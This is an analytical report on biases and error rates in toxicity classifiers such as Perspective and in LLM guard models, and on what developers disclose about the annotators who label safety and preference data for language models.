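If people differ in how much toxicity they tolerate, a website could let each person choose a threshold. To estimate the benefit, Kumar and colleagues asked participants whether they personally wanted to see each comment. They then searched for the Perspective threshold with the best F1 score, once for all participants together, once for each demographic group and once for each person.

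The best shared thresholds, between 0.18 and 0.49, gave an accuracy of 0.37. Personal thresholds gave an average accuracy of 0.68, which the researchers describe as an 86% improvement. The paper's introduction reports a 22% improvement from thresholds for demographic groups, but the largest in its detailed results is 20.6%, for thresholds by age. Setting thresholds by religion raised accuracy to 0.41, and setting them by gender raised it to 0.40. Setting them by politics or LGBTQ+ status made no difference, and setting them by race slightly lowered accuracy.

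The 86% is probably much too optimistic, partly because the shared threshold is such a weak baseline. At 0.18, it would hide about 91 of every 100 comments in the sample. With the reported precision of 0.35, about 32 of those would be hidden correctly and 59 wrongly. To reach an accuracy of 0.37, it would have to be right about 5 of the 9 comments it let through. Participants would then have wanted to hide about 36 comments in 100, so hiding nothing would have been right for 64. At the upper end of the range, the same calculation gives 57. The shared threshold did worse than no filter because F1 does not count comments correctly let through, which favours thresholds that hide nearly everything.

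The researchers also appear to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same 20 ratings. When a participant wanted to hide none of the comments, the researchers set that person's threshold to the maximum, which is almost always correct for those 20 comments but might not be for the next 20. For another 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was zero, which would make Perspective hide every comment. A fair test would choose a threshold using some of a person's ratings and check it on the others. The demographic results are less vulnerable to this problem because each threshold is based on thousands of people's ratings. Those thresholds produced only small improvements.

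Changing a filter's threshold makes it stricter or more lenient, but doesn't change how the classifier ranks comments by toxicity, which it learned from its annotators' labels. Someone who enjoys friendly swearing but objects to politely worded racism would need a different ranking, which requires new training labels or a different model.

### Dialect, LGBTQ speech and reclaimed slurs

Hartmann and his co-authors also list African American English (AAE) among the kinds of speech that Perspective flags disproportionately. But the most detailed figures on the dialect come from classifiers that researchers trained on public Twitter datasets, so they don't measure how often Perspective wrongly flags AAE.

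The evidence about LGBTQ speech is more direct. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, who ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of these accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers explain that drag queens use mock insults among themselves to build solidarity and practise coping with hostility. Perspective receives only the text, so its scores don't account for whether an insult comes from a friend.

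The same problem affects reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility. Röttger and colleagues included such uses in HateCheck and tested two research models and two commercial services, including Perspective. The four systems classified roughly 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, and the commercial services did worst. All four handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. This is compatible with the finding that Perspective overreacts to swearing, because HateCheck tests whether systems can identify hate speech, and a service can give swearing a high toxicity score without classifying it as hate.

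Perspective's scores also depend on the language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a 2021 test by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A 2025 study by Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A filter that uses the same threshold for every language may therefore remove harmless German comments while letting abusive Hindi ones through.

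### Five commercial services compared

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective with similar services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud in *Lost in Moderation*, the most extensive comparison of this kind. They sent the services over five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements that express hate without slurs, and SBIC contains real posts with implied stereotypes. HateXplain has short, explicit posts, and Civil Comments has longer comments from news sites. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, then the share of harmful texts that it missed.

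| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
| Google Cloud | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |

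OpenAI's reported miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint. The researchers report 70.3% accuracy for OpenAI on this balanced dataset. With 5.6% of harmless texts flagged, that accuracy implies that OpenAI missed about 54% of the harmful texts.

Every service missed more hate on ToxiGen than on Civil Comments. For Perspective, much of this was due to the threshold. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones, but most of the hateful statements still fell below the threshold. Google Cloud's service had an AUC of 0.52 on HateXplain, close to guessing, so no threshold would have made it work well there.

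Perspective did much better on Civil Comments, with an AUC of 0.97. But this is Jigsaw's own dataset, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* points out that labels like these usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. The high score may therefore mean only that the classifier learned to predict how Jigsaw's annotators label comments.

*Lost in Moderation* measured how much a group's name contributes to a score by replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. It used 25,738 sentence pairs made from templates developed by Dixon's team and another 9,190 from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score in every dataset and on every service. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while the label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people usually lowered it slightly. OpenAI's scores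 changed the least overall.

Unlike this test, the error rates in the table depend on annotators' labels. Two of the researchers read 928 of the supposed false positives and thought that 2% to 13% were hateful, depending on the service. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Perspective had the highest share they considered hateful, so part of its measured over-flagging was a disagreement between the researchers and the dataset's annotators.

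The same reading gives a rough breakdown of each service's errors. Neutral statements that name a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives and 15% to 27% of the other services'. Jigsaw had published its own study of this error and run a public competition to reduce it, which may explain the difference. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of each service's false positives. These shares also depend on how many dialect posts the datasets contain, and they don't measure how often the services flag harmless AAE posts.

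### Why outsiders cannot trace the cause

If Perspective scores a friendly comment in African American English as toxic, the cause could be its annotators, their instructions or the texts in its training data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* argues that outsiders can measure a disparity between dialects but cannot tell which of these caused it, because Jigsaw did not document the annotators' demographics, the sources of the texts or the labelling procedures.

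Swapping words in a sentence can show that a word changes the score, but not why. If "gay" raises a score by 0.24, the cause could be strict annotators, a lopsided training sample, or both. Dixon's team could trace this error to the sample because they worked at Google, where they could examine the training data, change it and retrain the classifier, which an outside auditor cannot do.

Jigsaw released some of its labelled data, including the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments, and researchers have studied the people who labelled the Wikipedia data. Together these two datasets contain about two million comments, while Jigsaw trained a later, multilingual version of Perspective on 38 million records. Findings about the annotators of the public datasets may therefore not apply to the people whose labels shaped the current service.

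Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. New annotators, new instructions, new texts or a new way of normalising the scores could each have caused the drop. An auditor who finds that over-flagging fell between two dates has the same difficulty identifying the cause.

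We know a lot about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors, including descriptions of its models, training data and evaluations of its own biases. Hartmann and his co-authors caution that the amount of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than services "nobody can inspect". In the five-service comparison, Perspective wrongly flagged fewer harmless Civil Comments and fewer harmless ToxiGen statements than any other service.

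OpenAI's moderation service, also free, creates a similar problem. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested it on reader comments from German newspapers, notes that the underlying model is not public and that users cannot retrain it. OpenAI can also change the model behind its "latest" version without changing the name customers use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a project that tracks decisions by the service and several language models over time. Such monitoring can detect a change but cannot determine whether new labels caused it.

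### Filters around language models

Language-model developers use moderation services to check what users ask and what models write. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whether these checks wrongly block text about some groups more than others. They tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and services from Google Cloud and Anthropic on seven datasets, including film and television content.

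For each group, they divided the false positive rate for texts about that group by the rate for the whole dataset:

suppression of group i = FPRᵢ / FPR

If a service wrongly flags 2% of all harmless texts but 3% of those about disabled people, the ratio is 1.5. The researchers found that services were more likely to wrongly flag texts about seven of nine groups, including men and white people, but not texts about straight people or Christians. The services did better on longer texts like those language models write than on short online comments.

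Services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBTQ and straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. These differences make the errors harder to correct by choosing different annotators. LGBTQ annotators might object to a harmless love story being labelled sexual, but a developer would need disabled annotators in the self-harm category to catch the errors about disability. The measure does not count harmful text that a service misses, so a service that blocked nothing would look ideal.

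The recent guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested in English performed much worse in some other languages. The table shows the results for the larger Qwen3Guard model and for PolyGuard. As in the English test, the harmless sentences resembled hate speech and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
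|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In Arabic and Hindi, the models could barely distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones (AUC between 0.54 and 0.59). They missed much or most of the hate in Hindi, but an audit that reported only false positives would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group in the table.

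The test also shows how much an audit depends on its own annotators. HateCheck's builders decided which sentences were harmless, and native speakers then labelled them. The French speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. A guard model that flags those sentences may be wrong, or it may match the judgement of many French speakers. For English, the builders kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with them, which makes guard models look worse compared with people.

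Operators also choose how to handle uncertain cases. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and in the figures above, such texts count as allowed. When the researchers counted them as flagged, the smaller Qwen3Guard model's false positive rate rose to between 78% and 85% in ten of the eleven languages. Two websites using the same guard could therefore block very different amounts of harmless speech.

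### Filtering the text that models learn from

An error in a training filter can affect everything a language model later writes, while a moderation error removes one comment. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* classifies 223 papers by how they used Perspective. Researchers compared it with other classifiers in 83 papers, used it to study online discussions in 50, filtered training data for language models with it in 29, and evaluated models with it in 61.

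Google and DeepMind have reported removing text that Perspective flagged from training data, including in work by Welbl and colleagues in 2021, and the AI company Cohere has described a related method. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, citing a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues for the effect on minority groups' text. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of how these groups talk, and may be worse at understanding them or writing as they do.

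How much of a group's text a filter removes depends heavily on the filter's threshold. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a collection and a filter removes it at twice the rate of other text. If the filter removes 5% of other text and 10% of the dialect, the dialect's share falls only from 1% to 0.95%. If it removes 35% of other text and 70% of the dialect, the share falls to 0.46%. Dolma's developers tested filters across roughly this range and generally got better models from stricter filtering, so a developer with plenty of text may have reason to choose the setting that removes more of the dialect.

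The average share also doesn't show which texts are removed. A filter that reacts to swearing could keep most formal writing by AAE speakers but remove much of their casual conversation. A model trained on the remaining text might then learn AAE mostly from articles and learn little about how people use it with friends.

AAE is rare in training data, making up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). This range alone doesn't show how much filters contributed, because AAE may also have been rare before filtering. A developer could find out by measuring AAE's share of the collection before and after filtering, and by asking AAE speakers to judge a sample of the deleted text.

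Public knowledge of current practice comes mostly from projects that document their data openly, such as Apertus and Dolma, whose filter was trained on Jigsaw's labels. The reports about Google, DeepMind and Cohere date from 2021 to 2024, so they don't show whether these companies still filter the same way. When Perspective closes, anyone who calls it directly will have to change tools, but the closure won't affect filters already trained on Jigsaw's labels or on text that Perspective scored.

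### Grading a model with the tool that filtered its data

Researchers have often used Perspective both to filter training data and to measure how toxic the trained model's output is. If a developer removes all web text that scores above 0.7, trains a model on the rest, and then counts how many of its replies score above 0.7, the model should do well because it has seen few texts that score as toxic on Perspective. Some of that improvement is real, since Perspective recognises many insults and threats. But the test cannot detect Perspective's own mistakes, because the same classifier filtered the data and scored the replies.

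The model may avoid writing friendly messages in AAE if the filter deleted them from its training data, and the grader will count this as a reduction in toxicity. The model may also learn to write hateful statements without slurs if the filter let them through, and the grader will miss those too. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen in the 2024 comparison, so a developer who used it for both filtering and grading could report that a model was safe when it still produced a good deal of implicit hate.

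*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* describes how researchers used Perspective's scores to label RealToxicityPrompts and to train methods that steer language models away from toxic text, then used Perspective again to evaluate the results. Under this evaluation, a classifier that copied all of Perspective's errors would score better than one that corrected them. The original annotators' judgements could pass through several models without anyone checking whether other people agreed with them.

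Perspective's scores also changed while researchers were using them to compare models. Pozzobon and colleagues used a different version of Perspective to rescore the same outputs from 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of language-model tests, and got a different ranking.

A developer could avoid this circularity by having people from outside the filter's annotator pool rate a sample of the model's replies. Using a different classifier helps only if its labels came from a different pool of annotators. Perspective would not be an independent check on a filter trained on Civil Comments, because both learned from Jigsaw's annotators.

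### What will replace Perspective

Hartmann and his co-authors have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After Perspective closes, researchers will be able to collect new ratings for those texts and compare them with the archived scores. But they won't be able to swap the group name in a sentence or rewrite it in another dialect and see how the score changes, unless the archive contains both versions.

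Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, covers seven languages. It largely preserves the influence of Perspective's annotators because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity along with the labels. Its developers warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, which is the error Perspective made with "holy shit, you are perfect!" Unlike with Perspective, auditors can inspect the model and its public training data and retrain it on other labels.

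Guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can take a written policy as input along with the text they are checking, rather than relying on a single built-in definition of toxicity. An operator could write that friendly swearing is acceptable and direct insults are not, and could change this rule without hiring annotators or retraining the model. Whoever writes the policy then makes part of the decision about what counts as toxic, which Jigsaw and its annotators used to make.

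The annotators still matter, because a policy needs interpretation. A rule against "demeaning language" leaves open whether a particular joke is demeaning, and the guard will probably apply the phrase much as the people or models that labelled its training examples did. A policy author who doesn't know that "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE won't think to write an exception for it. An instruction to allow reclaimed slurs may still fail, because the text often doesn't show whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets.

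A written policy makes it easier to test how the rules affect a guard model's decisions. Researchers can change one sentence in the policy, rerun the same model on the same texts, and count how many decisions change. To measure the annotators' effect, they would have to retrain the model on labels from different people, which requires the training data and some record of who labelled it.

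## What developers disclose about who labelled safety data

The fullest public accounts of who labelled safety data for language models date from 2022 and 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found that most of the information comes from three early projects: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's first assistant models and Meta's Llama 2.

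### OpenAI's forty contractors

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To choose them, the researchers compared candidates' judgements of sensitive text and rankings of responses with the researchers' own, and graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. The researchers write that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they also asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt comfortable judging. If they are right about the law, other developers who hire this way cannot set demographic quotas either.

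Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and 17 had a degree. Ten identified as Southeast Asian, six as white, three as Latinx and two as Black, and they could choose more than one answer. The published nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven people from seven other countries. The published ethnic categories do not include South Asian, so some Bangladeshis may have chosen Southeast Asian. Chalkidis treats the 53% who identified as Southeast Asian as people based in that region, but the published results cover ethnicity and nationality, not residence. Because the nationalities of some 22 contractors are unknown, Americans could have made up from 8% to 63% of all the contractors.

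The contractors followed written guidelines, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. When ranking responses for training, contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the rankings that shaped the model were not mainly judgements of harm. In the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

OpenAI at first also asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it meant guessing how somebody would use the text. Narrower questions replaced it, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Contractors who found "Holy shit, you are perfect!" friendly would probably still mark it as inappropriate for a customer assistant, so the wording of the question could matter more than who answered it.

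The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed on about 77%, so selecting people partly for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make them unusually likely to agree with each other. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Those comparisons therefore had no majority vote that could exaggerate the pool's leanings, but a single label doesn't show whether other contractors would have disagreed.

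Customers also influenced the data by writing 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI selected these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's researchers describe a looser method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They recruited Americans through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They had tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested the quality of their work was considerably lower. The researchers did not study this systematically.

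When Anthropic picked its regular contributors, roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers were producing about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The regular group eventually had around 30 members, about half of them from Upwork. Chalkidis reports that the annotators were almost equally split between men and women, and that 68% were white, 10% identified as LGBTQ+ and more than 70% had a degree.

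The dataset contains about 162,000 comparisons, of which about 44,000 concern harm. For these, workers tried to provoke a harmful answer and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses. Training treated the less harmful response as the better one. Anthropic let the workers interpret harm for themselves and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter quality control, but a small number of workers produced most of the data.

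These workers also wrote the prompts, so the same people supplied both the texts and the labels, either of which can skew a model. If none of them wrote about caste, for example, the reward model would have no examples of it, however carefully they labelled the rest.

Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of comparisons, a rate the researchers call poor. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from careless work, different standards, or pairs of responses that were almost equally good or bad.

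*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a related paper, gives more information about its participants. 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to say something bad, a practice called *red teaming*. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attempts. The researchers again left "harmful" undefined.

Of the 324 people, 115 completed a demographic survey. The paper's text describes white people as slightly over-represented, at 79% compared with 75.8% in the census, though its table gives 81.7%. This comparison makes the pool look more representative than it was, because only one respondent identified as Hispanic and ten as Black. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not check whether people from different groups attacked the models differently.

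They also asked three reviewers to rate the success of 1,000 attacks. Raters with the same transcript often disagreed about whether the model had said something bad. On a five-point scale, Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

### Llama 2, Llama Guard and open datasets

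Meta collected far more data for Llama 2 in 2023 but disclosed less about the people who labelled it. Chalkidis counts about 1.4 million comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. As at Anthropic, annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses. For safety, Meta gave them separate guidelines with instructions to write adversarial prompts. Meta describes testing annotators' grammar, reading comprehension and handling of sensitive topics, but it is unclear whether everyone who compared responses took these tests. Meta does not report the number of annotators or their demographics.

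For the first Llama Guard, released in 2023, Meta took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and generated new responses with a Llama model. Meta's red team then labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses under its safety categories. The model therefore learned from Meta employees' judgements about topics that Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen. Meta published the categories but no demographic profile of the red team.

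Seventy crowdworkers labelled BeaverTails, an open safety dataset that researchers at Peking University released in 2023. The researchers compare the workers' pay with the minimum wage in Beijing, which suggests that the pool was mostly Chinese. The questions and answers are in English, and a developer elsewhere who trains on them adopts these workers' judgements and the researchers' 14 categories of harm.

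The table compares the four pools behind the main preference and red-teaming datasets.

| Data | Annotators | Recruitment | Demographics | Agreement | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Upwork and Scale AI, several countries | Survey of 19 | 73% between annotators | Half the pool's demographics, second labels for most comparisons |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | About 30 regular workers, plus others | Mechanical Turk and Upwork, US | Published | 63% with researchers | A definition of harm |
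| Anthropic, red teaming | 324 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork, US | Survey of 115 | Kappa of 0.49 on whether attacks succeeded | Demographics linked to individual attacks |
| Llama 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in Chalkidis's survey | Almost everything about the people |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they do not show which pool was most consistent.

Other projects have published more. *LaMDA* (2022), about a Google dialogue model, reports that it used 116 safety annotators from an American pool and includes a table of their demographics. It acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 are over-represented among its crowdworkers. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study, breaks down its American participants by ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability. About 24% were Black and 13% Hispanic, much higher shares than in Anthropic's survey. But these figures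 combine the people who attacked the models with those who labelled the results, so the makeup of the annotators alone is unclear.

### Harmful text labelled in Kenya

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported that OpenAI had paid Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. It called this kind of filtering a necessary step in reducing violent and sexual material in training data, and said Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support.

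Chalkidis cites this report and two others on outsourced data work, mostly in poorer countries, and notes that the developers do not acknowledge work on this scale in their documentation. The contractors in the InstructGPT survey had a different task, ranking the model's responses, so the survey provides no information about the people in Kenya.

The reporting establishes that OpenAI used this labour and how little the workers earned, but not that the workers' values changed what ChatGPT treats as harmful. They sorted text into categories set by OpenAI, and almost any group of annotators would give a graphic description of child abuse the same label. Cultural differences are more likely to matter for borderline hate speech. Comparing OpenAI's detector with one trained on other annotators' labels could measure the workers' effect, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

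### Replacing people's judgements with a model's

Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* in 2022 to train a harmless model without human labels of harm. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a language model drafts a response, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, a judging model compares two responses under a principle and estimates the probability that each is better. These probabilities replace human harmlessness labels in training the reward model. In Anthropic's original version, people still judged helpfulness.

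In the earlier example, seven of ten annotators preferred "Congratulations on a perfect score" to the friendly swearing. A judge model that gives the polite reply a probability of 0.7 creates the same training target, but this 0.7 measures one model's confidence instead of the share of annotators who preferred that reply. The developer can cheaply collect millions of these labels, but they all come from the same judge, so its biases do not average out as independent mistakes would.

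Later methods give a model a longer written policy. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, a model reasons about OpenAI's safety policy before answering. OpenAI then trains on the reasoning and answers that a judging model has scored highly. Chalkidis notes that this removes the need for people to write out the reasoning. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 documentation that it trained the models to follow its safety policies.

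People still choose the principles. Anthropic based some of Claude's on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and added others that encourage considering non-Western perspectives. According to Chalkidis, a later principle on disability rights most likely came from a study in which about 1,000 American adults helped decide what a constitution should contain. Anthropic describes the method as replacing the implicit values set by human feedback with explicit ones. Outsiders can read and criticise a published constitution, but not a crowdworker's private standard.

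How a judging model applies a principle depends on its own training, as is also true of guard models and their written policies. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints the prompt that its researchers gave a judging model. The prompt tells the model to use its "overall judgement" and to consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care", and then to answer yes or no. The researchers decided that immodest advice can count as harm, but they did not specify who has to find a response offensive. Earlier annotators' dislike of swearing, for example, can therefore persist in a system even if nobody has collected new harm labels for it.

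People also check the judge's work, but they may see only part of it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 125,000 comments for training, and native speakers labelled just under 3,000 for testing. GPT-4o had already narrowed the collection to the roughly 10% of conversations it had flagged as toxic. The native speakers could therefore correct its false alarms but had little chance of finding abuse it had missed, because most of that would be in conversations they never saw.

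### Six students and 1,275 borderline prompts

Small groups of people still label safety data in 2026. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) presents AIMS, a dataset built to teach safety classifiers to consider what a user wants. The researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset. From the rest, they selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The choice of annotator is likely to matter most for these borderline prompts.

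Six university students described the user's intention in each prompt and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers then reduced the ratings to safe or harmful. The students, four men and two women aged about 20 to 25, came from several countries, spoke fluent English and did the work as part of a course. They could consult WildGuardMix's categories of harm but had to decide for themselves what counted as uncertain. The median time per label was 57 seconds.

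Of the 1,275 prompts, 1,050 (82%) had a label from only one student, and 225 had labels from two or more. Ferrao and colleagues put all 225 in the training set, so every label in the validation and test sets depends on one student's judgement. One of their examples, a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back, is labelled "completely harmful", though other people might well consider it a joke.

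The researchers split the range from 0.35 to 0.65 into six equal bands and gave each student one. If the student with the highest band was unusually lenient, the prompts with the highest classifier scores would be labelled as safer than the other five students would have judged them. Researchers can use the 225 shared prompts to check for this, but not to correct the rest of the labels.

The students agreed moderately on whether the shared prompts were safe or harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa). If about half of the prompts were harmful, two students would have given opposite labels about 22% of the time. The researchers stress that most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point scale, but a one-point disagreement between the two middle points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", reverses the final label.

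The students' labels differed from the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts, in both directions. Since the students disagreed among themselves nearly that often, much of this difference may be ordinary variation between people. In a controlled test, switching from the original labels to the students' raised the average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding their descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822. The gain from the new labels alone is small, and the researchers did not compare it with the effect of using six different annotators. They tested their main classifiers on five outside benchmarks, so the main results did not depend on the single labels in their own test set.

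Some experiments in AIMS also depend on Google's Gemma 3 to judge whether a classifier described a user's intention faithfully. On 100 examples, its judgments matched a domain expert's 74% of the time, while a second person's matched the expert's 80% of the time. By this measure the model was almost as good as another human annotator, but the measure relies on one expert's judgments.

### What recent documentation says

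Six students on a university course are better documented than the people who labelled data for most commercial models. The table shows what Chalkidis found about annotators in the documentation of each model family's latest model.

| Model | Release | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | None |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | None |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta combines human data from vendors with model-generated data |
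| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Outside platforms manage the workers |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |

Anthropic made a similar statement for Claude 3, listing the workers' tasks as choosing preferred responses, evaluating responses and attacking the models. That statement does not give the number of workers or their countries, demographics, instructions or agreement rates. For the first Gemini model, Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but did not say whether those projects included preference judgements.

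OpenAI's disclosures changed the most. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 of OpenAI's annotators, found that they were more likely to be white and American, and argued that annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect. OpenAI published another annotator survey with InstructGPT. Chalkidis found no information about how OpenAI hired or selected annotators for GPT-4 or any later model he examined.

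Chalkidis suggests that companies say little about annotators partly to protect trade secrets, but thinks other reasons matter more. Their reports now concentrate on new capabilities, their methods of collecting human feedback may have changed little, and they rely more on model-generated data. Meta, for example, said that models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data. A company's silence about annotators therefore does not show that it has stopped using them. Chalkidis could not tell from the documentation of Claude 4 and GPT-5 whether their developers used human labels or, if they did, how.

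His survey ends with GPT-5, so it does not cover the system cards of 2026. Among the developers of the six families, he found that only Anthropic had published its preference data, the comparisons from 2022. Researchers can have a different pool of annotators label those comparisons and retrain a reward model on the new labels. For the newer commercial models, they have neither the comparisons nor a description of the original pool.

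## Experiments on preference data and reward models

Outside researchers can test how the choice of annotators affects open language models, though they cannot retrain commercial ones. They tune one copy of a model on each annotator group's ratings and compare the copies' outputs.

### Tuning language models on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. The researchers took prompts about gender from existing safety and bias datasets, including BeaverTails and Anthropic's red-teaming data. An "uncensored" language model, one without safety filtering, wrote the responses. To vary the responses, they sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.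 They selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and each participant rated five for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each response received about three ratings for each quality.

The groups' ratings differed modestly. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, so if 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 26% of men would. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 1.27 times liberals', and Black participants' odds were 1.44 times White participants'. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity.

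The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each comparison, they took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and tuned a separate copy of every model on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

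| Groups compared | Quality rated | Who gave higher ratings | Difference after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women | Women's models scored 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants' models scored 0.046 higher |

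These differences did not extend to the other quality. For example, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings and models tuned on men's did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

### Why higher ratings can lead to a lower score

Conservative and Black participants gave the responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. This is possible because DPO learns from pairs of responses, and Ali and colleagues treated the response with the higher rating as the preferred one. The loss for each pair is

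loss = −ln σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

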